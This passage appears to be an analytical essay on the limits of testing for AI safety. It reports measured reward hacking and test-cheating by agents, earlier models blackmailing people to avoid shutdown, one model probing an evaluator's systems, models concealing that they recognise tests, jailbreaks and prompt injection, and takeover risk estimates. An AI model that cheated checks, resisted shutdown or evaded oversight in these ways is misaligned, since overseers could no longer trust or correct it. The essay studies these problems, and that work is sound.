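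Developers can also look inside the model. This is central to *AI is easy to control* (2023), an early statement of the optimistic case by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. They argue that parents and courts manage to influence human behaviour without direct access to anyone's brain, whereas AI developers can read and change every number in the network and choose the data it learns from. Belrose and Pope therefore call AI systems "white boxes", as opposed to black boxes, whose workings are hidden.

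This kind of access is enough for training, since the algorithm that adjusts the weights works without anyone knowing what they mean. Certifying a model is harder. Inspection could in principle provide the confidence that Littlewood and Strigini could not get from testing alone, much as the theory of materials does for a bridge. But researchers would have to know which internal patterns lead to bad behaviour and show that none are present. They can do this only in part, so for now developers depend heavily on watching what models do.

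### The cost of long tasks

A trial is cheap only if judging its result is cheap too. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives models tasks that people have also done. It then estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon has been doubling every few months, so METR keeps needing longer tasks and has to find out how long each one takes a person.

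*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Testers would have to buy at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a well-known set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000.

Measurements of AI ability become less precise when the tests don't keep up with the models. In January, METR (2026) reported that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes it hard to tell where a model's ability ends. By April, the plausible range for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and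 found that a plausible systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, although it would hardly change the estimated speed of progress. Staff time is also short, and METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it measures some models late and skips others.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Tasks that need judgement are especially difficult to score because software cannot mark them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its own researchers had to read and score every attempt. According to Newsroom America's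 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the evaluations useful, so models are still weak at this work.

The time needed for checking also limits safety tests. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model does something harmful in fewer than one in 1,000 long projects, and a specialist needs a day to check each project. The developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would take one specialist about twelve years to check. Other AI models could check the projects much faster, but this helps only if people can trust them to notice failures.

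### Ceilings, floors and real work

Kelly and colleagues (2026), a group of Google researchers, argue in *Humanity's First Exam* that the usual tests measure the best a model can do and don't show the worst. Someone who relies on a model also needs to know how badly it can do in ordinary use. The researchers collected 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

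Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a question counted as passed only if a model answered it correctly every time, over repeated tries and close variants, the average for those five fell to 86%. Visual mistakes, such as misreading a picture, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text.

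Kelly and colleagues deliberately picked the kind of question that trips models up, so these percentages can't be used as failure rates for everyday use. But the drop from about 97% to 86% shows how much a single try can miss. Even a perfect score on 544 questions drawn at random from ordinary use would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, or one in 180.

Real work also differs from test tasks in ways that more trials cannot correct. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of the differences. In METR's original tasks, software marks the answers, no other AI agents take part, resources are seldom limited, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take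 four to eight. On METR's tasks, by contrast, the best public models succeed half the time at lengths of up to 27 hours.

The two sets of figures cover different models and different kinds of work, so they don't give an exact size for the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes them as evidence that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what models can do. For safety, overestimating ability errs on the side of caution. It would be more worrying if good behaviour carried over from tests to real work as poorly as ability seems to.

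### Abilities that nobody can test in full

A complete test of the most dangerous abilities would itself do the damage. Testers can't let an amateur try to release a deadly virus to find out whether a model would make that possible. They can ask the model about laboratory technique, or watch volunteers work with harmless organisms, and then estimate the risk from the results. To learn whether a model could shut down a power grid, they can build a replica of the control network, but the replica lacks the real grid's undocumented equipment and the staff who would notice an attack.

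Gene-splicing researchers got around a similar difficulty by weakening the bacterium while leaving the foreign gene intact to study. Weakening an AI model doesn't work when the ability being studied is itself the danger, because testing a model too weak to take over a computer network doesn't reveal what a stronger one would do there. Developers can instead test a strong model in a sealed environment, but this removes the real people it might persuade and the real money it might spend, so making the test safer also makes it less like actual use.

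A failed attempt is also hard to interpret, because someone else may later succeed with the same model by using different instructions or tools, or more computing time. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

The scale of use also limits what testing can show. If a model answers a billion requests a day, a fault that appears once in a million requests will appear a thousand times a day. For minor faults this is almost an advantage, because developers soon see them and can correct them. But if a fault is so serious that even one occurrence in a year would be too many, testers would need to show a failure rate below one in 365 billion. That would take more than a trillion trials without a failure, or about three years of the model's entire traffic. The same ratio holds for any system. To show by testing alone that less than one failure is likely during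 some period of use, testers need three times that amount of use without a failure.

Developers could follow the nuclear regulators and rely less on any one model by limiting what it may do and having a separate system monitor it. If the monitor fails on one dangerous action in 10,000, and its failures are independent of the model's, the combination is far safer than either part. However, the monitor is often another AI model trained on much the same data, so the two may fail together, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes even though they worked separately.

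## Fast feedback that shows the real fault

The 3/n rule works only if someone notices every failure. Often people miss some, and then running more tests or getting the results sooner doesn't help much. How soon a result arrives is easy to confuse with whether it reveals the fault. A boiler's pressure gauge gives an immediate reading, but it does not show a crack growing inside the plate.

Suppose a new program has 100 faults that testers can see easily and 10 that they almost never notice. Each cycle of testing and repair removes half of the remaining visible faults but only 1% of the hidden ones. After n cycles, 100 × 0.5^n visible faults and 10 × 0.99^n hidden faults remain, on average.

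| Cycle | Faults found in this cycle | Visible faults left | Hidden faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 50 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 12.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9.3 |

Seven cycles leave fewer than one visible fault but more than nine hidden ones. If the programmers worked ten times as fast and completed 70 cycles, about five hidden faults would remain. Getting that number below one would take 230 cycles, or only four with a new method that caught half of the hidden faults each time.

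The programmers would also probably think the program was almost finished, because they found 50 faults in the first cycle and hardly any in the seventh. But more than 90% of the remaining faults are ones they can't see.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stops an engine from knocking, which happens when fuel in the cylinder explodes too early. Anyone could hear the improvement within seconds. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

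Some of the harm also showed quickly. In 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after breathing concentrated fumes of the compound, and manufacturers made its production safer. The harm to the public was harder to see. A government committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and reported in 1926 that it found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal slow damage. In 1979 researchers reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests. The United States banned leaded petrol for road cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

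So the design loop worked for knocking and for acute poisoning, and failed for damage that built up over years. But people could have acted without waiting to see that damage. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and several warned in the 1920s against spreading it through city streets.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* uses leaded petrol as an analogy. Wentworth considers the objection that anything capable of killing everyone would be more obvious than the harm from lead. He replies that the immediate cause of a catastrophe may be obvious while the conditions that allowed it are not. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and something else might do the same on a larger scale before anyone traced the cause. He doesn't think this story is likely and offers it only as an illustration.

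### Rewarding people for having no visible errors

Lead's effects were hard to see because of how the body works, but Wentworth is mainly concerned with faults that people make hard to see by the way they try to remove them.

He imagines a software executive, worried about errors, who pays developers a bonus when fewer error messages appear on a dashboard and docks their pay when more appear. The developers can fix the faults, but it is easier to delete the code that reports them. The program then fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before, and the trouble probably gets worse because nobody is now looking for its causes.

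Wentworth thinks that *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the rewards come from people's judgements, works in the same way. Training removes the faults that people notice and favours outputs whose faults they overlook. Because people overlook some mistakes systematically, this happens even if the model is neither clever nor trying to deceive. Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods because he knows of no other that makes problems harder to see. He expects a developer of very powerful AI to notice some problems, train until they no longer appear, and mistake this for having solved them.

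Companies set up incentives like the executive's all the time. Wentworth argues that organisations do hide problems at every level, often unintentionally, and that the problems tend to come out only after a disaster. He answers the objection that civilisation has survived these incentives by saying that it is hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century abilities.

That answer explains why past concealment was not fatal, but it makes the argument depend on how much damage AI systems could do before anyone noticed. It also leaves out that companies survive partly because they usually have more than one source of feedback. The executive could call some customers. Rewarding a measure makes it unreliable, but people can keep other measures that they don't reward.

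The history of RLHF fits this more moderate version. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* explains that the technique made chatbots much less likely to produce racist and misogynistic answers. It also made them flatter their users, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers noticed the flattery and began to measure it. A more recent example is closer to the dashboard. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewarded its AI agents for honesty, and the agents learned to collect the reward by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic noticed and rolled back the training run.

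### Not knowing what to look for

Even without such incentives, people may miss a fault because they don't know to check for it. Wentworth imagines asking an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. Nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and nothing prompted the model to mention it. More tests of how well the generator produces power would not have revealed this risk.

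An AI system could perhaps tell people which questions to ask, but Wentworth gives an example in which they couldn't judge its advice. A medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them, even if they debate in front of him. He could test the recipe, but only by mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. Consulting a human expert has a similar problem, because people who know little about a subject can't easily tell good experts from bad ones.

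People can't reach some goals by trial and error, because they have no result to check. Wentworth takes this point from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and see which work. But there is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because he could be pleased with a bad decision. If people use a measure in place of the goal, they may improve the measure without achieving the goal. For instance, a police force can reduce reported crime by discouraging people from reporting it.

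Wentworth concludes that trial and error is unlikely to be enough for alignment, because working out what people want is part of the problem. This is persuasive for broad goals such as a good society. But overseers often want something more definite that they can check, such as an agent that does not delete files without permission. People can also sometimes make a vague problem testable, as researchers do when they hide a known answer from the judge in an experiment.

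### Work that software can check

AI systems now do some work in fields with almost perfect feedback, such as computer-checked proofs and code that comes with tests. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, predicts in *What's Easy Now?* that the availability of accurate feedback will set the limits of what coding agents can do. An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, so it can produce good results even if its first attempts are poor.

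Brooker therefore expects agents to find the software underneath a database easier to build than a website in the long run, although most people think the website is easier. Engineers can specify precisely what the database software must do and let machines check it. People have to judge whether a website is pleasant to use, and their judgments are slow and inconsistent. Agents are also weak at designing the overall structure of a program, where experts recognise quality but cannot define it, and at writing programs whose parts run simultaneously, where a mistake may silently corrupt data.

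In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. The reviewers could tell that the papers were bad, but oversight would be harder if models learned to make a poor paper look like a good one.

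Rewards for checkable work can also be gamed, because a test checks only what its author thought to include. A program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. The developer then gets fast, exact feedback that doesn't show whether the program solves the problem.

### How often models cheat

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports catching several companies' models doing this. The models exploited bugs in the scoring code or altered the task to get impossibly high scores. They understood that users would not want them to cheat, and said so when asked.

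In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models cheat on research tasks. They gave 17 models 38 tasks without inviting them to cheat. Eighteen were narrow tasks that required a specific piece of software. The other 20 were open-ended, more like a whole research project in which a model might choose the experiment, run it and report the result. Models cheated in 2.9% of attempts at the narrow tasks and 30.5% of attempts at the open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, every model that took part wrote its own evaluation and graded itself.

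The tenfold difference fits the idea that cheating is more common where work is hard to check, but the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways, such as the shortcuts available. Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of cheating in 51 records, and in 30 it came in the last third of the work. A reviewer who checked only the start of a project would therefore usually have found nothing wrong.

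*CheatBench* measures cheating by planting opportunities for it. A typical task asks an agent to work out where a photograph was taken by looking at what it shows. A clue in the image file points to another file that contains the coordinates. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the coordinates does. Phan and colleagues tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, and overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

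In a protein-design task, the earlier Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected. It then wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, but opened the file in its next action. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less than the others.

The results also depended heavily on details of the test. Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, cheated in 42% of cases when it worked through Meta's own software and in 97% when it worked through a general-purpose program. A single rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a different setting. Phan and colleagues add that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

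*BAITBENCH* (2026) used a similar method for machine-learning tasks, such as ones where some examples appear in both the training and test data. AI judges classified 57% of submitted solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 83% for one kind of shortcut and 16% for a task with no real pattern to find. Prompts that stressed valid results did not reliably reduce the rate.

The newest models do much better on at least one test. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for other companies' models, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. *CheatBench* had also found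 low rates for Opus 5.5 and high rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the difference between developers is probably real.

Gray Swan argues that even low rates of cheating matter because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent cheats 0.8% of the time and each opportunity is independent, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. A test of known shortcuts may also miss less clearly defined faults. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November review of GPT-6.2 Astra, says the model is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", whether or not the user wants it. This is one commentator's impression, but it concerns work for which nobody has a precise test.

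Testers who use only ordinary conversations can miss such a fault. In an Anthropic experiment described in *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, which often rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but in ordinary conversation it behaved as well as the normal version and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could still get it to do things it would otherwise refuse by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

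### Helping people to judge

Judging work is often easier than doing it. A person who can't solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute, and many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave this as a reason for optimism in 2022. If this holds widely enough, people can oversee systems that are better at the work than they are. Scalable oversight tries to extend this advantage, for instance by having AI systems point out what a judge would miss.

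In *debate*, two AI models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote passages, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. When other AI models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

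These judges did much better than Wentworth's medieval lord, but they lacked only the text of a story and could understand the right passage once they saw it. The lord doesn't know the chemistry he would need to understand the explanation. The experiment therefore supports debate where judges are missing information, but it is weaker evidence for debate where they couldn't follow the argument even with all the information in front of them.

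Another approach is to train a model to criticise work. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI did this for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). When the code contained naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

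Using a judge's verdict as a training reward is riskier than just asking for the verdict, because training reinforces whatever persuades the judge. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes an experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge raised the judge's score but usually not accuracy. Training on demonstrations first largely corrected this.

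Developers can also look for feedback inside the model. The company Goodfire gave small models mathematical puzzles along with a file of answers they were told not to open. Under ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time. According to Booth, Goodfire says it sharply reduced this reward hacking by penalising it during training with a *probe*, a small program that detects a particular pattern of activity in the network. So far Goodfire has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Wentworth's objection to RLHF could also apply here, since a model trained to satisfy a probe might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

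### Fewer faults, or fewer visible ones

Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) makes the most detailed case for optimism. In early 2025, he was worried enough about models lying and cheating to write an internal memo at Anthropic. He later decided the memo had been too pessimistic.

Anthropic's main measure is an automated audit, in which an AI auditor receives a scenario, such as a threat to shut the model down, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. Another AI model judges the record. Leike calls this a very imperfect measure but the best available. On this audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Several earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained its models on examples and prompts aimed at such behaviour,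 and its measured rate was essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to match the higher stakes. Anthropic says its November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, match or outperform its recent ones on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

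A developer that trains against its own measures might improve its scores without removing the underlying faults, so results from outsiders are more convincing. In *CheatBench*, an outside benchmark, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 49% of cases on average and its successor Opus 5.5 in about 11%, leaving out the test of flattery, which works differently. If Anthropic did not train on very similar traps, this is good evidence that it removed some of the underlying tendency to cheat. But Opus 5.5 still cheated in 62% of cases when Phan and colleagues asked it to prove an open conjecture and left a link to a claimed proof where the model could find it.

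Leike does not think this kind of progress will continue by itself. Like Hubinger, he thinks people can still follow what models produce, which they rely on to write training examples and check test results. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear criterion of success. The team made little progress, and he isn't sure why.

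His plan is to build an AI system that is about as good as people at alignment research and let it work on the harder problem. He argues that alignment researchers could follow its work because it would be in their own field, and that they can measure progress in many parts of that field. A reader of the essay objects that tasks that don't look fuzzy also require judgement. Someone who writes a program for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to examine more closely. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, and nobody could check every decision.

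Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, is much more worried. He told an audience in Toronto in November that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue goals of their own and people could no longer stop them. One reason, according to the introduction to his lectures, is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and a model penalised for cheating sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. In that case, a falling rate of detected cheating could mean that the problem was getting worse.

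He does not calculate the risk and says any figure is a subjective opinion. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance of a takeover at about even, and he hopes the real chance is much lower. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September he had estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three.

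The measurements so far don't settle whether Leike or Christiano is right. The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that training can remove faults as well as hide them, while the experiment with visible graders shows that a serious fault can survive a whole class of tests. The two agree about what the present methods depend on. In an October BetaKit article, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that RLHF is extremely difficult to scale and "will probably break down at some point". He expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

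## An environment that does not fight back

If models that are penalised for cheating learn to cheat more cleverly, as Christiano fears, their developers face an opponent that adapts to their repairs. Most engineers never face one. An *adversary* is anything that searches for a system's weak points or adapts to its defences. Engineers usually call protection against accidental faults *safety* and protection against adversaries *security*, and a precaution that works for one may do little for the other. For example, if a tank has two relief valves that each stick once in a thousand uses, and they stick independently, both will stick together only once in a million uses. But a saboteur who can jam one valve can usually jam the other, so the second valve delays the saboteur by only a few minutes.

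A defence can also give an opponent something new to use. After the hijackings of September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

### What searching does to a small failure rate

Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a program fail. Someone who uses the program ten times a day, without trying to break it, will see a failure about once every three years. Someone looking for failures who makes 10,000 independent tries will find at least one failing input with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. After 50,000 tries, the probability is over 99%.

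The searcher needs only one success. Anyone who learns the failing input can repeat it at will, so for those people the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to close to 100%. Real searchers also do better than the formula implies, because they can use near misses to decide where to look next.

The designer must cut the failure rate to about one in a million to keep the searcher's chance of success over 10,000 tries to 1%. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about three million trials without a failure. The result would still apply only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs differently.

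AI has made it much easier to search for security flaws. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* (2026), written in November by a former employee of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes six weeks of AI systems exposing such flaws in existing software. The author is still optimistic, because defenders can run the same searches and fix thousands of easy flaws. This works when there are few enough flaws for defenders to fix them all.

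### Spam and bacteria

In January 2004 Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Filters had begun to learn which words were typical of spam, and senders responded by padding their advertisements with ordinary text. Twenty years later the security company Kaspersky still classed about 47% of the world's email as spam. But most people see little of it, and Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam.

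Filters could contain spam because senders earn so little from each message. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues took over part of a spam network and counted 28 sales from nearly 350 million emails. A sender who needs over 12 million messages to make one sale can't make a profit once a filter stops most of the messages that used to get through. Filters can also miss some spam, since an advertisement that gets through wastes only a few seconds. Neither point applies to a carefully written email that persuades one accountant to transfer a million dollars.

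Bacteria adapt to antibiotics without planning anything. A drug kills the susceptible ones, and any that happen to resist it survive and multiply. Methicillin was introduced in 1959 to treat infections that penicillin no longer cured, and resistant bacteria were found within two years. Drug-resistant infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. With each new antibiotic, the problem is tractable for some years and then returns.

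Doctors can make adaptation much harder by combining drugs. Suppose one bacterium in ten million resists drug A by chance, and one in ten million resists drug B. An infection of a billion bacteria will contain about a hundred that resist A and a hundred that resist B. But if the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one bacterium in a hundred trillion resists both, so the infection probably contains none. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Resistance to the combination still develops when patients get the wrong drugs or stop early.

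Adaptation isn't inevitable, either. Penicillin still works against the bacterium that causes syphilis after eighty years. So knowing that an opponent exists isn't enough to predict how well it will do.

### Inputs designed to fool a neural network

In 2013 researchers discovered that they could make an image-recognition network misidentify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. They called such pictures *adversarial examples*. Other researchers soon proposed defences, but most failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers just accepted at a leading conference, and broke six completely and a seventh in part. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen more in 2020.

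Much the same happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. They had tested against existing attacks, whereas real attackers can study a defence before attacking it.

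Researchers in image recognition have made slow progress on a narrow version of the problem. On a standard set of small pictures, where the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, the best defences classified about 45% of attacked pictures correctly in 2018 and about 75% by 2025. Without an attacker, good networks get well over 95% right.

Attackers of language models look for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Its experts took ten minutes to find one that worked across a wide range of harmful biological requests in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The later model's defences made the search take about forty times as long but did not prevent the jailbreak.

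Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that in 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a leading model, three days after its release because someone had told officials about a jailbreak. He adds that until then people had taken it for granted that determined experts could jailbreak anything.

Models that read email or web pages are also open to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the model reads. Nobody has found a reliable way to make models ignore such instructions, but developers can limit what an attacker gains. *AI Security Issues Are Social Engineering Issues* recommends giving each program only the authority its current task requires. An agent that summarises email, for example, does not need permission to send any. The paper describes this restriction as necessary but not sufficient. It also reports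 that security experts admitted it was nearly impossible to introduce everywhere, because people would have to rebuild or abandon every layer of existing software.

### Why cryptography does better

Cryptographers face opponents, including governments, with large budgets and years to work, yet people safely send credit card numbers over public networks billions of times a day. To steal encrypted data, attackers usually take a key or exploit a programming error rather than break the underlying mathematics.

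One reason is that cryptographers can state exactly what they want to prevent. In a standard definition, an attacker picks two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to guess which it was. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a chatbot, so developers and attackers can disagree about whether a defence has failed.

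The computation required also favours the defender. Each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, while the user hardly notices the extra work. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them. The fortyfold gain against jailbreaks is equivalent to adding between five and six binary digits to a key.

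Cryptographers also attack each other's designs in public before anyone relies on them. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited proposals for encryption and signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and 69 candidates entered the first round. Early in 2022 Ward Beullens broke one of the finalists, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Specialists had studied the idea behind SIKE for eleven years, which shows that long scrutiny, though good evidence of security, is not proof. NIST's first standards, published in August 2024, included neither scheme.

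Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on such problems, with results found by an internal Claude model and proofs checked by computer. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time, which threatens the defender's computational advantage over an attacker.

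A simplified comparison shows why. If an attack takes 2^n steps, raising n from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the attacker's work by 2^1000. If it takes n^(log₂ n) steps, a typical quasi-polynomial formula, the same increase multiplies the work by only about two million. Both attacks are impractical at these sizes, but larger keys add far less protection against the second.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm does not break the two standards. The group expects the attack to improve and advises organisations to keep moving to the new systems. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

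The process worked well here. The goals were precise and the proofs public, so specialists could determine within days which systems the attack affected. But the attack came two years after NIST issued the standards, and an attacker with a similar model would have kept the result secret. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that separate, unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

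### Training as a search

Jailbreakers are ordinary adversaries, but overseers also have to deal with training itself, which resembles the evolution of bacteria. Suppose one answer in 10,000 gets a high score because of a mistake by the grader. A training run that samples millions of answers will include hundreds of these and reinforce whatever produced them. Reward hacking can therefore develop without any intent to deceive.

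AISI's tests of cheating fit this account. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the institute ran five leading models 475 times each and all five cheated. More capable models did not cheat more than weaker ones, so the institute attributes the cheating mainly to how developers trained the models. It does not think the models were trying to deceive. Yet when the testers asked afterwards, the models in less than half of cases identified their cheating and called it wrong.

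In one misconfigured test that had no solution, a model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. It failed because AISI had built them securely. Such systems need the same defences whether the model means harm or is only trying to finish its task.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth's essay, discusses whether developers could repair a model of this kind by trial and error. It considers an AI system that is roughly *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. Its author hopes that such a system would help by searching its own reasoning for hidden schemes. In the discussion following the reply, Wentworth objects that training can reward convincing reports of a search rather than the search itself, and that faking a report may be easier than searching.

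The author compares the problem to teaching algebra. A student might pass a test by watching the teacher's face, but the teacher can leave the room and set harder questions, and each further pass is some evidence that the student understands. An imagined critic objects that answers show what a student can do, not why the student does it. The author responds that if a beaver builds a dam over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, researchers learn something about what the beaver wants. The critic replies that a beaver doesn't know it is in an experiment.

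The essay puts the chance of success at about 11% by multiplying developers' chances of surviving three problems: sudden jumps in ability (75%), deception (50%) and confusion about the goal (30%). These numbers are guesses. The author and Wentworth agree that the plan would probably fail, but disagree about whether anyone can know this in advance. Wentworth argues that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and should ignore the easy measurement. This argument goes too far for reward hacking, where outside tests have detected real improvements, but it is a serious objection to tests that a model can recognise.

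### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 a record of one of its alignment tests and asked what the conversation was for. The model almost always identified the purpose correctly.

Later models seem to recognise tests more often and to mention it less. In AISI's testing, as reported in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

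Researchers therefore also look inside the network. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Sharma used probes on 15 models and found that larger models were steadily better at distinguishing tests from real use. Probes can show that a model holds this information, but not that the information affects its behavior.

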